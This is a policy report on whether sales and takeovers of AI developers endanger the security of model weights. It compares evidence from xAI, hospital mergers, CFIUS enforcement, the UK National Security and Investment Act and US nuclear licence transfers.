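xAI had several security lapses before SpaceX bought it. In 2025 an employee accidentally published a digital key on GitHub. The security firm GitGuardian found that it gave access to at least 60 private models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. In May somebody at xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission, and Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI promised stricter reviews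 and round-the-clock monitoring. In August Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because using the share button had also made them public.

None of these incidents shows that anyone copied xAI's weights. The leaked key let its holder send questions to private models, which gives much less access than downloading them would. The change to Grok's instructions is more worrying for the security of the weights, because it shows that one insider could get round the company's internal controls.

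In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, which is roughly RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). Buying xAI did not itself oblige SpaceX to maintain this standard, though some state AI laws now require large developers to publish security frameworks.

### Breaches around mergers

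Starwood and Twitter are famous partly because things went wrong, so they cannot show how often takeovers damage security. Hospitals offer better evidence, because US law requires them to report large breaches of patient data. In *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, Clement (2023) matched those reports to hospital mergers between 2010 and 2022.

Hospitals that merge may differ from those that don't, so Clement used hospitals that would merge at least two years later as the comparison group. The probability of a breach was about 3 per cent in that group and 6 per cent for hospitals in the year before and the year after their merger closed.

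| Group or type of breach | Comparison group | Around a merger | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties, any breach | 3.2% | 6.1% | Yes |
| Buyers | 1.8% | 4.1% | Yes |
| Hospitals being bought | 0.9% | 2.5% | No |
| Hacking | 0.5% | 2.6% | Yes |
| Staff errors and misconduct | 2.7% | 3.5% | No |

The result for buyers suggests that a takeover can expose the buyer's own systems as well as those it acquires. Joining the networks explains only part of the increase, because hacking rose from 0.14 to 1.41 per cent in the year before closing, when the hospitals' systems were normally still separate. Clement suggests that news of a merger attracts hackers, who may assume that a hospital with money for an acquisition can also pay a ransom. The deal may also distract managers and technical staff from security.

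Hospitals may also find and report more breaches during a merger because lawyers and consultants are looking for problems. Clement doubts that this explains the whole increase, since ransomware attacks, which are hard to hide, also became more common. But she could not rule out delays in reporting, and some of these percentages are based on small numbers of hacks.

The estimated increase was 3.5 percentage points when the hospital being bought was bankrupt or losing money, compared with 4.6 points in other deals, so her results do not support the idea that distressed sales are especially risky. Clement suggests that hackers find struggling hospitals less attractive, or that some had already closed. A failing AI developer might still attract hackers, because its weights could be worth stealing even after its money ran out.

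Liang, Srinivas and Xue (2025), in *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches*, followed 5,072 listed US companies from 2004 to 2021 and found that those making more acquisitions had more breaches. They argue that the effect depends on how different the buyer is from the company it acquires. If so, a retailer or an advertising group might have more trouble protecting an AI developer than a cloud company would.

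Both studies count many kinds of breaches, mostly of personal data. Neither measures thefts of model weights, and the hospital figures cannot give the probability of such a theft. A hospital has to let thousands of staff open patient records, while an AI developer can restrict access to its weights to a small group.

### Whether the market already disciplines buyers

There is a serious case that buyers need no official check. A company that pays billions for an AI developer has a strong interest in keeping its weights secret, because a leak could destroy part of what it bought. Larger companies can also afford security teams that a start-up cannot. The American Hospital Association (AHA 2019) argues similarly that larger hospital systems often have more money, experts and technology to devote to cybersecurity. Many of the hospitals it represents want to merge, but its point is plausible.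 If Google bought a small developer that had only reached SL2, the weights would probably be safer afterwards.

Clement found that breaches rose less in deals involving listed companies, which have to answer to shareholders and regulators. The 76 purchases by private equity firms and property investment trusts had only seven breaches, all due to staff errors or misconduct. That is too few for a firm conclusion, and these investors have no hospital network of their own to connect to the one they buy. Contrary to the association's argument, breaches were still more common when Clement extended the period to three years after closing. If larger owners do improve security, the benefit seems to come slowly.

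Weak security can also lower the price a seller gets. In July 2016 Verizon, the American telephone company, agreed to buy Yahoo's internet business for $4.83 billion. Yahoo then disclosed a breach from 2014 affecting at least 500 million accounts, and another from 2013 affecting more than a billion. In February 2017 the companies cut the price by $350 million, or about 7 per cent. They also agreed to split the cost of some lawsuits and investigations, while the part of Yahoo that Verizon was not buying remained responsible for shareholders' claims.

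A cut of that size gives other sellers a reason to invest in security. But Yahoo's breaches came to light before the sale closed only by luck. If the company had disclosed them a year later, Verizon would have paid the full price. Even the reduced price was based on incomplete information. In October 2017, four months after the purchase closed, Verizon announced that the 2013 breach had affected all three billion Yahoo accounts, which put the discount at about 12 cents per account.

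A buyer can get a price cut only if it finds the problem before paying. Marriott missed the hackers in Starwood's network, and Nortel's buyers said nobody had told them about the intrusion at Nortel. A buyer can hire specialists to search the network and try to break in, as some hospital buyers do, but skilled hackers hide well and a bankruptcy auction leaves little time to look.

The discount also penalizes the seller for past neglect without obliging the buyer to improve security. Verizon could have spent the $350 million it saved on anything.

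### When outsiders bear the cost

Even a buyer who knows all the risks may spend too little on security, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose better protection for a model's weights would cost $40 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the owner $500 million, the protection would save it $20 million a year on average, so a purely commercial owner would not buy it. But if thieves would also use the model to do $2 billion of damage to other people, the protection would save those people another $80 million a year on average. The total saving of $100 million would far exceed the cost, but the owner would still lose money by paying for the protection.

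These numbers are invented, but model weights may well fit the pattern. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights might never compete for the owner's customers, but it could use the model to attack power companies or government departments, which have no say in the owner's security budget.

In principle, lawsuits can make the owner bear more of these costs. Clement tested whether patients' growing willingness to sue had made hospital mergers safer between 2018 and 2022. Breaches caused by staff fell before deals closed, but a rise in hacking more than offset this. Her results conflict on whether hacking rose mainly before or after closing, so they don't show clearly when a buyer should be most careful. They do suggest that pressure from customers does more to reduce breaches by careless employees than attacks by outsiders.

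That pressure would be even weaker for model weights. Marriott knew whose records the hackers had reached, and those guests could sue or complain to a regulator. People harmed by an attacker using a stolen model would first have to find out which model it was and which company had lost it.

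## Allied-country owners: T-Mobile US and the fast track for trusted investors

T-Mobile US is one of the three largest mobile phone companies in the United States, and Deutsche Telekom of Germany controls it. When T-Mobile bought its American rival Sprint, CFIUS approved the deal on condition that the merged company protect certain data. Unauthorised people still got access to some of that data, and in 2024 T-Mobile agreed to a $60 million penalty. Critics can cite the case as proof that an owner from an allied country may still have poor security. Defenders of CFIUS can reply that the committee set security rules for this owner and punished it for breaking them.

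### The agreement and the penalty

T-Mobile signed its mitigation agreement in 2018 because the merged company would have a foreign owner. The merger closed in April 2020. According to CFIUS, T-Mobile broke the agreement between August 2020 and June 2021 by failing to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any damage. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed US national security. It sent a first notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case in 2024.

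T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) quotes the company as saying that the problems affected information from "a small number of law enforcement information requests". Police and intelligence agencies use such requests to get records about suspects from phone companies, so the requests can reveal whom the government is investigating. T-Mobile stressed that the data never left the law enforcement community.

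The company also said it had reported the problem "in a timely manner", but CFIUS found that it had failed to report at least some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS has not explained what harm the incidents did, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the exposure was. The penalty was by far the largest that CFIUS had disclosed, and the only one where it named the company, according to Hunton's *CFIUS Fines T-Mobile $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access and Breach Response*.

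No public evidence suggests that Deutsche Telekom asked for the data or received it. T-Mobile attributed the problem to combining two American networks, much as hospitals become more exposed to hackers around a merger. An American company that bought Sprint could have made the same mistake, and CFIUS would have had no power to fine it.

The agreement did not prevent the exposure, but it gave officials a rule to enforce. They took about three years after the last incident to enforce it. The penalty was small for T-Mobile, equal to less than seven hours of its 2024 revenue. CFIUS can fine a company up to the value of the deal, which was about $26 billion for Sprint.

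If thieves took a model's weights, the duty to report quickly would be more useful than a fine three years later, which would not get the weights back. A government that learned of the theft within days could warn likely targets and help the developer fix the security gap before the thieves came back for the next model.

### What American-owned carriers faced

American-owned phone companies answer to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. In September 2024 AT&T agreed to pay the FCC $13 million after hackers stole data on about 8.9 million customers from a supplier's cloud storage. The supplier should have deleted the data years earlier. AT&T also promised to keep better track of customers' data and supervise its suppliers more closely.

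The FCC's rules also apply to foreign-owned carriers. In the same month, T-Mobile settled with the FCC over several other breaches, agreeing to pay a $15.75 million fine and spend the same amount on security. T-Mobile therefore had both the FCC and CFIUS checking its security, while AT&T had no CFIUS agreement to comply with.

A closer comparison is the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, which US officials attribute to China. AT&T and Verizon, both American-owned, confirmed in December 2024 that the hackers had targeted them. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the campaign had compromised several phone companies and that the hackers had copied some information subject to law enforcement requests. This was similar to the data in T-Mobile's case, except that a rival state had apparently obtained it.

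The German-owned T-Mobile US paid $60 million over data that, by the company's account, stayed with law enforcement. By the end of 2025, no federal fine had become public over Salt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers broke into American-owned companies. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that carriers have a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling in November, after a change of leadership.

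The difference is partly fair, because T-Mobile had broken a promise to the government, while the other companies were victims of a highly capable intelligence operation that even good security might not have stopped. T-Mobile says its defences kept the same hackers away from sensitive customer information. This is the company's own account of a single campaign, so it's weak evidence that the CFIUS agreement had improved its security.

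### Other broken agreements

Two other penalties from 2024 involve problems that could easily arise in the sale of an AI company. In one, the buyer of certain assets had agreed that the sensitive ones would go to a protected subsidiary, but they did not go there as agreed when the deal closed, so the foreign buyer might have gained access to them. The parties agreed to an $18 million penalty, and the buyer had to give up its interest in the subsidiary. Model weights could be exposed in the same way if engineers copied them to the wrong servers on the day of the sale.

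In the other case, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left the security director's post vacant and ended the board's security committee. The company paid $8.5 million. Twitter lost its heads of security and privacy within two weeks of Musk's takeover. If a foreign owner of an AI developer did something similar, an agreement of this kind would give officials grounds to act.

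When a company breaks its promises, CFIUS sometimes sends a letter recording the violation instead of imposing a fine, usually when a first offence was accidental, limited and harmless. Its examples include failing to keep protected information on a separate network and failing to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. A developer that left its weights exposed might get only a letter if it could show that nobody had taken them.

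An owner can be careless with security without breaking any CFIUS rule. The committee can penalize a company for failing to make a mandatory filing, giving it false information, or violating a mitigation agreement or order. If CFIUS cleared a French buyer without conditions and hackers then stole the model weights, the buyer would have done none of these things.

Enforcement also seems to have eased. Officials found some violations during site visits in 2025. The committee's report for that year discloses no fines, though Pillsbury cautions that there may have been some. Under its February 2025 investment policy, the Trump administration prefers agreements that companies can complete "within a specific time", whereas T-Mobile's duty to prevent unauthorised access to its data had no natural end date.

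### Investors from four favoured countries

US rules already give special treatment to investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which CFIUS lists as "excepted foreign states". Germany is not on the list, so Deutsche Telekom could not have used the exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determinations*, a country qualifies if it has a robust process for screening foreign investments and coordinating with the United States on investment security. The test measures how well a government screens investors, which is little evidence of how well its companies protect their networks.

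Close ties with the United States also matter. When CFIUS added New Zealand in January 2022, it cited the country's "intelligence-sharing relationship with the United States" and defence cooperation, according to JD Supra.

An investor from one of these countries must itself pass the tests in the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). A company must have its legal home and main place of business in the United States or an excepted state. At least three-quarters of its directors must be nationals of those countries, as must any foreign individual who owns 10 per cent or more of it.

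Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum excepted ownership*, owners from those countries must also hold a majority of the company if its shares trade mainly on an exchange in the United States or an excepted state, and at least 80 per cent if they do not. An investor loses the exception if, in the past five years, it has misled CFIUS, broken a mitigation agreement or seriously violated certain sanctions or export rules, but not for losing customers' data to hackers.

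Investors who qualify are exempt from mandatory filings, and CFIUS cannot review some of their property deals and smaller investments, as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *CFIUS Five Eyes Exceptions Complete* explains. The committee can still review any purchase that gives them control of a US business. A qualifying British company could therefore buy an AI developer without filing, but CFIUS could review the deal.

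CFIUS could not normally review the same company's purchase of 15 per cent of the developer, even if the stake came with a board seat and access to technical information. The investor might learn a good deal about how the developer trains and stores its models, and no one in the US government would have to ask how it protects that information.

### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury is also preparing a fast track for investors from a much wider group of countries. It announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 and began a pilot with some of the foreign investors who file with CFIUS most often. Investors who chose to take part would complete a long questionnaire before they had a deal to file, so officials would already know who owned and managed them when a deal came along.

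The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), published in February, contains a draft of the rules. In September, Fitzgerald reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) that the Treasury expected to launch the programme in 2027.

The draft has 15 eligibility questions, and one wrong answer excludes an investor. The table groups the questions by subject. Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026) lists the adversary countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

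| Subject | An investor cannot join if |
|---|---|
| Filing record | It has filed fewer than three separate deals in three years, or expects to file none in the next 12 months. At least one past filing must have ended in clearance or in an inconclusive reply to a declaration. |
| Compliance | CFIUS has notified it in the past five years of a material false statement or a breach of an important mitigation term. |
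| Official lists | It or its parent is on a US sanctions list, export control list or list of Chinese military companies. |
| Location | It or its parent has its headquarters in an adversary country, or more than half of its employees, all its factories or all its research centres are in such countries. |
| Ownership | An adversary government or a listed entity owns more than 10 per cent of it or can appoint a director, or another owner from an adversary country holds more than 25 per cent. |
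| Management | Any director or officer is a national of an adversary country or mainly lives there. |
| Suppliers | As far as it knows, it uses or resells equipment from certain listed entities. |

The question about past violations could have excluded T-Mobile US until at least 2028, since CFIUS sent its first notice of penalty in 2023. It might not exclude the parent, Deutsche Telekom, because it covers only the companies that want to join and their parents. The draft lets an investor count its subsidiaries' deals towards the three filings it needs, but the question doesn't cover those subsidiaries' violations. Deutsche Telekom could perhaps avoid exclusion by applying without listing T-Mobile, unless CFIUS had sent the parent a notice too. Officials would still learn about the penalty from the questionnaire, which asks about earlier mitigation agreements.

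### What the programme asks about cybersecurity

None of the 15 questions is about whether the investor can keep hackers out of its network. The questions about suppliers come closest, because equipment from a hostile manufacturer could contain a hidden way in. But a company could buy all its equipment from trusted suppliers and still leave its passwords on a public website.

The longer questionnaire would require an investor to describe its "policies, practices, trainings and controls" for cybersecurity, risk management, data, intellectual property, buildings and supply chains. The Treasury Department sets no minimum standard for any of these and does not ask for an outside audit. The draft also does not explain what would happen to an investor whose answers were poor.

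The draft questionnaire has no direct question about past breaches. Some might come up in answers about foreign enforcement cases since 2020 that led the investor to take remedial action. Investors are also asked whether a court or other authority has found them guilty of stealing intellectual property, but not whether anyone has stolen it from them.

Other questions would be more useful for protecting model weights, because the answers could show officials whether weights are likely to end up on an investor's own network. Investors would have to say whether they have access to the data, intellectual property and computer systems of the companies they own, and how their representatives on those companies' boards pass information back to them. They would also have to certify that their answers were complete and accurate.

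Officials could therefore learn more about an allied investor's security than they might in an ordinary review, and they would decide how to use that information. CFIUS explains that the programme leaves its legal powers and procedures unchanged, so officials would still judge each deal by threat, vulnerability and consequence.

### The case for a fast track

CFIUS has limited staff and approves most of the deals it reviews. Over the past five years, it approved about 70 per cent of them in the first stage and more than 90 per cent in the end, according to Treasury figures. The number of deals fell from a peak of 440 in 2022 to 325 in 2024, then rose again in 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy in 2025* (2026).

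Difficult cases take up more of the committee's time than they used to. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 116 investigations in 2024, up from 67 in 2015. Some lawyers advise clients to allow five or six months for the whole process. If officials didn't have to trace the shareholders of the same Japanese bank every few months, they would have more time for an unfamiliar buyer with hidden owners.

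The government also wants foreign investment. The White House counts more than $5 trillion in pledges from foreign governments and companies to invest in the United States, though CSIS notes that some remain aspirational. Slow reviews could discourage investors from allied countries, who can usually invest elsewhere.

Defenders of the present system say that 45 days is too short to judge a buyer's security, and advance vetting could also help with that. Officials could study an investor's security for months before any deal, ask outside experts to test it, and use the results in several reviews. They would have to repeat the work from time to time, because a good security team can leave. The Treasury has asked the public how often investors should update their answers.

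But the programme may not save much time. HSF Kramer notes that many frequent investors already get clearance in the first 30 or 45 days. Officials would still have to examine the American company in each deal and any other foreign investors outside the programme. Sidley also found the benefits unclear, because the Treasury promises neither shorter deadlines nor fewer questions.

The rule about three filings would limit the programme's effect on AI companies. It suits state investment funds and large investment firms that buy many stakes. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led in the number of separate deals in 2025, according to Pillsbury. These funds and firms often leave a company's files where they are. A foreign manufacturer that wanted to buy its first American AI developer and move the weights onto its own servers would probably have too few past filings to join, so it would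 go through an ordinary review.

Some investors want more than a head start, and CSIS reports that comments on the draft proposed lower filing costs and a presumption that participants' future deals carry less risk. That presumption might be reasonable for ties to China, which the programme examines in detail, but it would be harder to justify for cybersecurity, where an investor may only have submitted copies of its policies.

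### Owners who hide

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favours a tough policy towards China, supports the programme's goals but thinks it deals with the wrong problem. The group's paper *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026) argues that the main danger is hidden ownership, because honest investors would volunteer for the programme while hostile ones could set up an American company without disclosing who was behind it.

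One of Swift and Soh's examples is Wright USA, which insured officials of the CIA and FBI. The Chinese group Fosun acquired it in 2015, and CFIUS looked into the deal only afterwards. By then, they write, Fosun had access to personal information about tens of thousands of intelligence officials. The case supports nationality-based review, because even excellent security at Wright USA would not have kept its records from its owner.

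Their example of Lattice Semiconductor is less convincing. Canyon Bridge, a California-based investment firm with money from the Chinese state, offered $1.3 billion for the chip maker in 2016. The parties eventually filed with CFIUS, and President Trump blocked the deal. CFIUS can review a purchase by a foreign-controlled company even if that company has an American address, but officials have to find out who controls it.

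A buyer's location in an allied country can also obscure who owns it. CSIS describes a German pharmaceutical company that wanted to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS objected because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. The draft programme would probably exclude such a buyer, since its questions cover parents and large shareholders as well as the investor.

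Swift and Soh want the Treasury to enforce the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies to disclose their real owners. They say the Treasury has exempted more than 99 per cent of the companies that Congress meant to cover. Better ownership records would also help in a case like Character.AI's, where the winning bidder's parent at first tried to stay anonymous.

They would also bar investors from more countries, including those the Commerce Department classifies as non-market economies and those that help rival states avoid sanctions. They want Congress to let CFIUS review some new businesses that foreigners set up in the United States, which mostly escape review because nobody has bought an existing company. A rival state could use such a business to hire an AI developer's engineers without buying shares in the developer.

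These changes would make it easier to find out who owns a company. They would not affect a German or Japanese owner that disclosed every shareholder but had poor security. Swift and Soh do not discuss investors' own cybersecurity. When the Treasury asked whether the programme needed more eligibility criteria, they proposed excluding more countries. The Treasury could also require a recent independent test of each investor's network, which most frequent investors could afford. It would then learn more about the investors who volunteered, but a careless investor could avoid the test by staying in the ordinary review.

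## Reviews that also cover domestic buyers: UK investment law and US nuclear licences

CFIUS can review only foreign buyers, so a stricter fast track would still not cover American buyers. Two existing systems cover domestic buyers too. The UK government can review the purchase of a sensitive business whoever the buyer is, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve every new holder of a nuclear power plant's licence.

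### Why the UK reviews British buyers

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* took effect in January 2022 and applies to both British and foreign buyers. Officials can review a deal when the buyer's shares or votes in a company pass 25, 50 or 75 per cent, or when the buyer gains material influence over a company or control of an asset such as land or intellectual property.

The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), a statement of how ministers expect to use the act, helps to explain why British buyers are not exempt. Hostile investors may hide behind other companies, including British ones. The statement also treats carelessness as a risk in its own right, giving the example of "a UK company with poor information security" that buys a sensitive part of a business. CFIUS cannot review a purchase by the US equivalent, a loyal domestic company that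 is bad at keeping secrets.

A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before taking control of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, or the purchase is void. For other deals notification is voluntary, but officials can call in a deal for review up to five years after it closes, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *UK FDI* (2026).

Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for closer assessment. The assessment can take another 75 working days, or longer if the buyer agrees. The minister in charge then either clears the deal or issues a final order, which can set conditions, block the purchase or reverse it. To issue an order, the minister must be satisfied that the purchase itself creates a risk to national security.

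### When an AI company falls under the act

Artificial intelligence is one of the 17 areas, but the definition is narrower than the name suggests. Under *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that define the areas, a company counts if it researches AI or develops products that use it for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
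- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

A frontier developer that sells a tool for finding software flaws would fall under the third. A company that offers chats with fictional characters might not fall under any of them, even if its users' conversations are very intimate.

The government plans to redraw this definition. In July 2025 it proposed to add companies whose work creates or improves the capabilities of AI, and to leave out those that only use off-the-shelf AI internally. Some of those who sent the 25 responses on AI complained that the new version would still cover routine, low-risk business, and others wanted a threshold based on computing power. In March 2026 the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) set out a narrower version, limited mostly to companies that create or modify AI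 systems. That would suit model weights better than the present list of purposes, because a developer would qualify by building a model, whatever its customers do with it. The changes need new regulations, which the government intended to bring to Parliament later in 2026.

The act has a wider gap, though, because the duty to notify applies only to purchases of companies. Someone who buys only a company's assets, including its model weights, does not have to tell the government. Officials can still call in such a deal if they learn of it, and the government says it is more likely to do so when the assets relate to one of the 17 areas. If a British company had sold its models, app and user accounts as Character.AI did, a buyer like Smirks and Pangs could have closed the deal without telling the government.

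Officials look for deals that nobody has notified. They called in six such deals in the year to March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), which summarises the government's latest figures.

### How officials assess risk

Officials consider three kinds of risk when they decide whether to call in a deal. Target risk depends on what the company or asset does, or could do in the wrong hands. Acquirer risk depends on the buyer's past behaviour, its intentions, its ties to hostile states and its existing capabilities, which the government says include "security capabilities". Control risk depends on how much influence the buyer gains, so it is usually higher for a full takeover than for a small stake.

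This test covers careless buyers more easily than CFIUS's test, which defines a threat by someone's intent and capability to do harm. A British retailer that planned to move a frontier model's weights onto a badly defended network would score high for target and control risk. Its weak security would also raise its acquirer risk, even if no one doubted its loyalty.

The BVCA, which represents private equity and venture capital investors, objected to an earlier draft of the government's statement. It asked how a sensitive target could threaten national security if neither the buyer nor its degree of control raised any concern. This is a fair question, because a sale adds no risk if the company carries on exactly as before, even if its security was always poor. The government now says some targets are so sensitive that it has to investigate regardless of the buyer. An investigation may be reasonable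 in such a case, but an order would be harder to justify unless the sale itself increased the risk.

In one of the government's worked examples, a British investor is buying 49 per cent of a British AI start-up whose technology could have military uses. The investor has no known ties to a hostile state, so its acquirer risk is probably low, but a complicated fund structure hides its ultimate owners. Officials might call in the deal to study the technology. They would also check who owns the investor, and might look at the start-up's security processes and management. The government doesn't mention checking the investor's own security, although a 49 per cent shareholder might well get access to technical information.

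### How often British buyers face a review

The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. Buyers linked to the UK took part in 52 per cent of the called-in deals and in five of the nine that ended in a final order. The table compares UK-linked buyers with buyers linked to China. It uses figures from Clifford Chance and the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), and takes China's share of notifications from White & Case.

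| | UK-linked buyers | China-linked buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted notifications, 2025-26 | 72% | 2% |
| Called-in deals, 2024-25 | 48% | 32% |
| Called-in deals, 2025-26 | 52% | 30% |
| Final orders, 2024-25 | 11 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Final orders, 2025-26 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Clifford Chance concludes that the law is not a tool directed at foreign buyers. That is partly right, since officials do investigate deals with British buyers and impose conditions on some. But British buyers lead the table mainly because they notify so many deals. Per notification, a China-linked buyer was about 20 times as likely as a British one to face a call-in, so nationality, or something closely related to it, still makes a great difference.

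The label "UK-linked" also covers more than British owners. The Cabinet Office counts a deal under a country if, for example, the immediate buyer or its ultimate owner is headquartered there, so one deal can count for several countries. A foreign group that buys through a London subsidiary can therefore be counted as UK-linked. One such buyer may be Pen10, which bought Amiosec, a maker of cyber security products for the British government. The final order lists Pen10 as a UK company, but Menon (2025), in *Australia’s Pen10 gains security clearance to buy UK cyber-defense company*, describes it as Australian. The published totals do not show how many of the five final orders in 2025-26 concerned buyers with no foreign owner.

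### What final orders require

Eight of the nine final orders in 2025-26 let the purchase go ahead with conditions. Several recent orders resemble CFIUS mitigation agreements, and some deal directly with security.

Manx Telecom, a phone company on the Isle of Man, provides services to the UK government. In April 2026 the minister approved its sale to Dunlop Bidco on condition that it set up a Cyber Security Group. Under the UK Government's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026), this group must carry out the company's national security work and maintain its "cyber security posture", with a senior executive to oversee it. Dunlop Bidco is a vehicle for an infrastructure fund managed by CVC DIF and the telecoms company JT Group, according to the Guernsey Competition & Regulatory Authority's *Proposed acquisition of joint control of Manx Telecom Trading Limited*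 (2025). The order binds both the vehicle and Manx Telecom, so it would not matter much if the vehicle had no security record of its own.

The March 2025 order on Amiosec is less specific about security. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Amiosec Limited by Pen10 Ltd* (2025) requires Amiosec to keep the security and governance promises it had already made in its contracts. The companies must also tell officials before they transfer or substantially change the parts of the business that supply the government with sensitive products. A similar duty would be useful in the sale of an AI developer, because officials would learn of a later resale of the weights before it happened.

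Clifford Chance's *Ain't no place like home* (2025) describes another order, which requires security-cleared board members, a chief security officer and a security sub-committee at Ultra PMES, a defence supplier. The UK government can also require regular site inspections and staff interviews as a condition, according to its *National Security and Investment Act 2021* guidance on compliance and enforcement.

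The takeover of Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, seems at first to be the best example of a competence test for a British buyer. Epiris, a British private equity firm, took control of the company in July 2022. The UK Government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) required the parties to strengthen their controls against unauthorised access to sensitive information and technology, and to let government agencies inspect the results.

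Sepura's history suggests a different motive. Its previous owner was Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, and the UK Government had accepted similar security promises when Hytera bought the company in 2017. Sepura attributes the 2022 order to its earlier ownership and says the government lifted it after the company returned to British ownership. The Cabinet Office's *Notice of final order revocation* (2024) mentions only "a material change of circumstance". Sepura has an interest in blaming the order on Hytera's ownership, but its account fits the dates. The radios were no less sensitive in June 2024, when the order ended, than they had been two years earlier. Officials who doubted Epiris's competence would have had less reason to stop inspecting its controls altogether.

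### Whether the UK tests competence

UK officials can test a buyer's security competence in a review, but the published evidence suggests that they give more weight to how sensitive the company for sale is and who the buyer has ties to. The security conditions mostly concern that company and often protect its work for the government. Such conditions can effectively limit a careless owner's influence, but they don't show that officials have judged the owner competent.

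The government has not published a minimum security standard either. A buyer cannot find out from the act or the government's statement how many security staff it needs, whether it must pass an independent test, or whether a frontier model's weights need something like SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders. Officials can therefore adapt their demands to each deal, but they could also treat two equally careless buyers differently without outsiders being able to tell.

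The government may give a buyer's competence at security more weight than it makes public. It can keep some or all of an order's terms secret, and it cleared 44 of the deals it had called in during 2025-26 without conditions. Some of those buyers may have satisfied officials about their security, or improved it during the review.

### How the act treats insolvency

When a British company becomes insolvent, a licensed professional usually takes charge. An administrator tries to rescue the company or sell it as a going concern, while a liquidator closes it and sells what is left. The act exempts appointing an administrator from compulsory notification, as the law firm TLT explains. But liquidators and receivers can gain rights over a company that amount to control, according to a guide by the law firm Blake Morgan, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. If the company works in one of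 the 17 areas, they may need the government's approval before they start.

The government has promised for years to remove this requirement. After a consultation that began in 2023, it planned to exempt liquidators, official receivers (who handle insolvencies for the state) and special administrators (who handle them in certain essential industries). TLT's *Making the UK's National Security and Investment (NSI) regime "more business friendly"* gives autumn 2024 as the expected date. Ashurst reported that the government announced the same exemption again in July 2025.

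The exemption had still not taken effect a year later. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the government never formally consulted on it in the 2025 review of the 17 areas, and so left it out of the March 2026 response. In its July 2026 annual report, the government promised to exempt "certain acquisitions". White & Case expect this to include the appointment of liquidators, but Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*, thought it unclear how far the government would go, especially with a change of prime minister approaching.

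The exemption would make little difference to who ends up with a model's weights, because it covers the liquidator who runs the insolvency, not the later buyer. A liquidator holds the files for a limited time and answers to a professional regulator, and waiting for approval of the appointment could delay urgent work such as paying the staff who guard the servers. Still, a liquidator may have no experience of protecting valuable software, so a short security checklist would be more useful than a national security filing.

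The rule on assets matters much more. A buyer must notify the government when a liquidator sells it the shares of a subsidiary that builds AI for cyber security, but not when the liquidator sells it only the subsidiary's weights and code. Insolvent companies often sell assets because buyers want to leave the debts behind, so the compulsory review is most likely to miss the sales where the seller's security is weakest.

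The UK government says it may consider control that a buyer gains through loans and similar arrangements, such as a swap of debt for shares. A credit fund that took over a struggling AI developer in this way could face a review even if the fund was British.

### How a nuclear plant's licence changes hands

US nuclear law starts with the owner's qualifications. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to own or run a nuclear power plant. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.80, bars anyone from transferring that licence without the NRC's written consent. The rule covers direct and indirect transfers, so a buyer cannot avoid it by buying the shares of the company that holds the licence.

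The new owner must give the NRC the same information about its technical and financial qualifications as a first-time applicant would. It has to show who will run the plant, what experience they have and how it will pay for the work. The NRC consents only if it finds the new owner qualified and the transfer otherwise lawful, and this applies to American buyers too.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.38, makes companies ineligible for a licence if foreigners own, control or dominate them. Congress relaxed it in 2024 for owners from most allied countries and India, as long as the NRC finds that granting the licence would not harm national security or public safety. Nuclear law thus tests for both nationality and competence, which is roughly what the critics of CFIUS want for AI companies.

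The rules also cover distressed sales. Involuntary transfers need the NRC's consent, as voluntary ones do. A lender can accept a plant as collateral, but it cannot take possession after a default until the NRC has licensed the lender or approved a transfer. A plant owner that files for bankruptcy must tell the NRC immediately. No comparable rule would stop a lender from seizing an American AI developer's weights, or alert a security agency that they were for sale.

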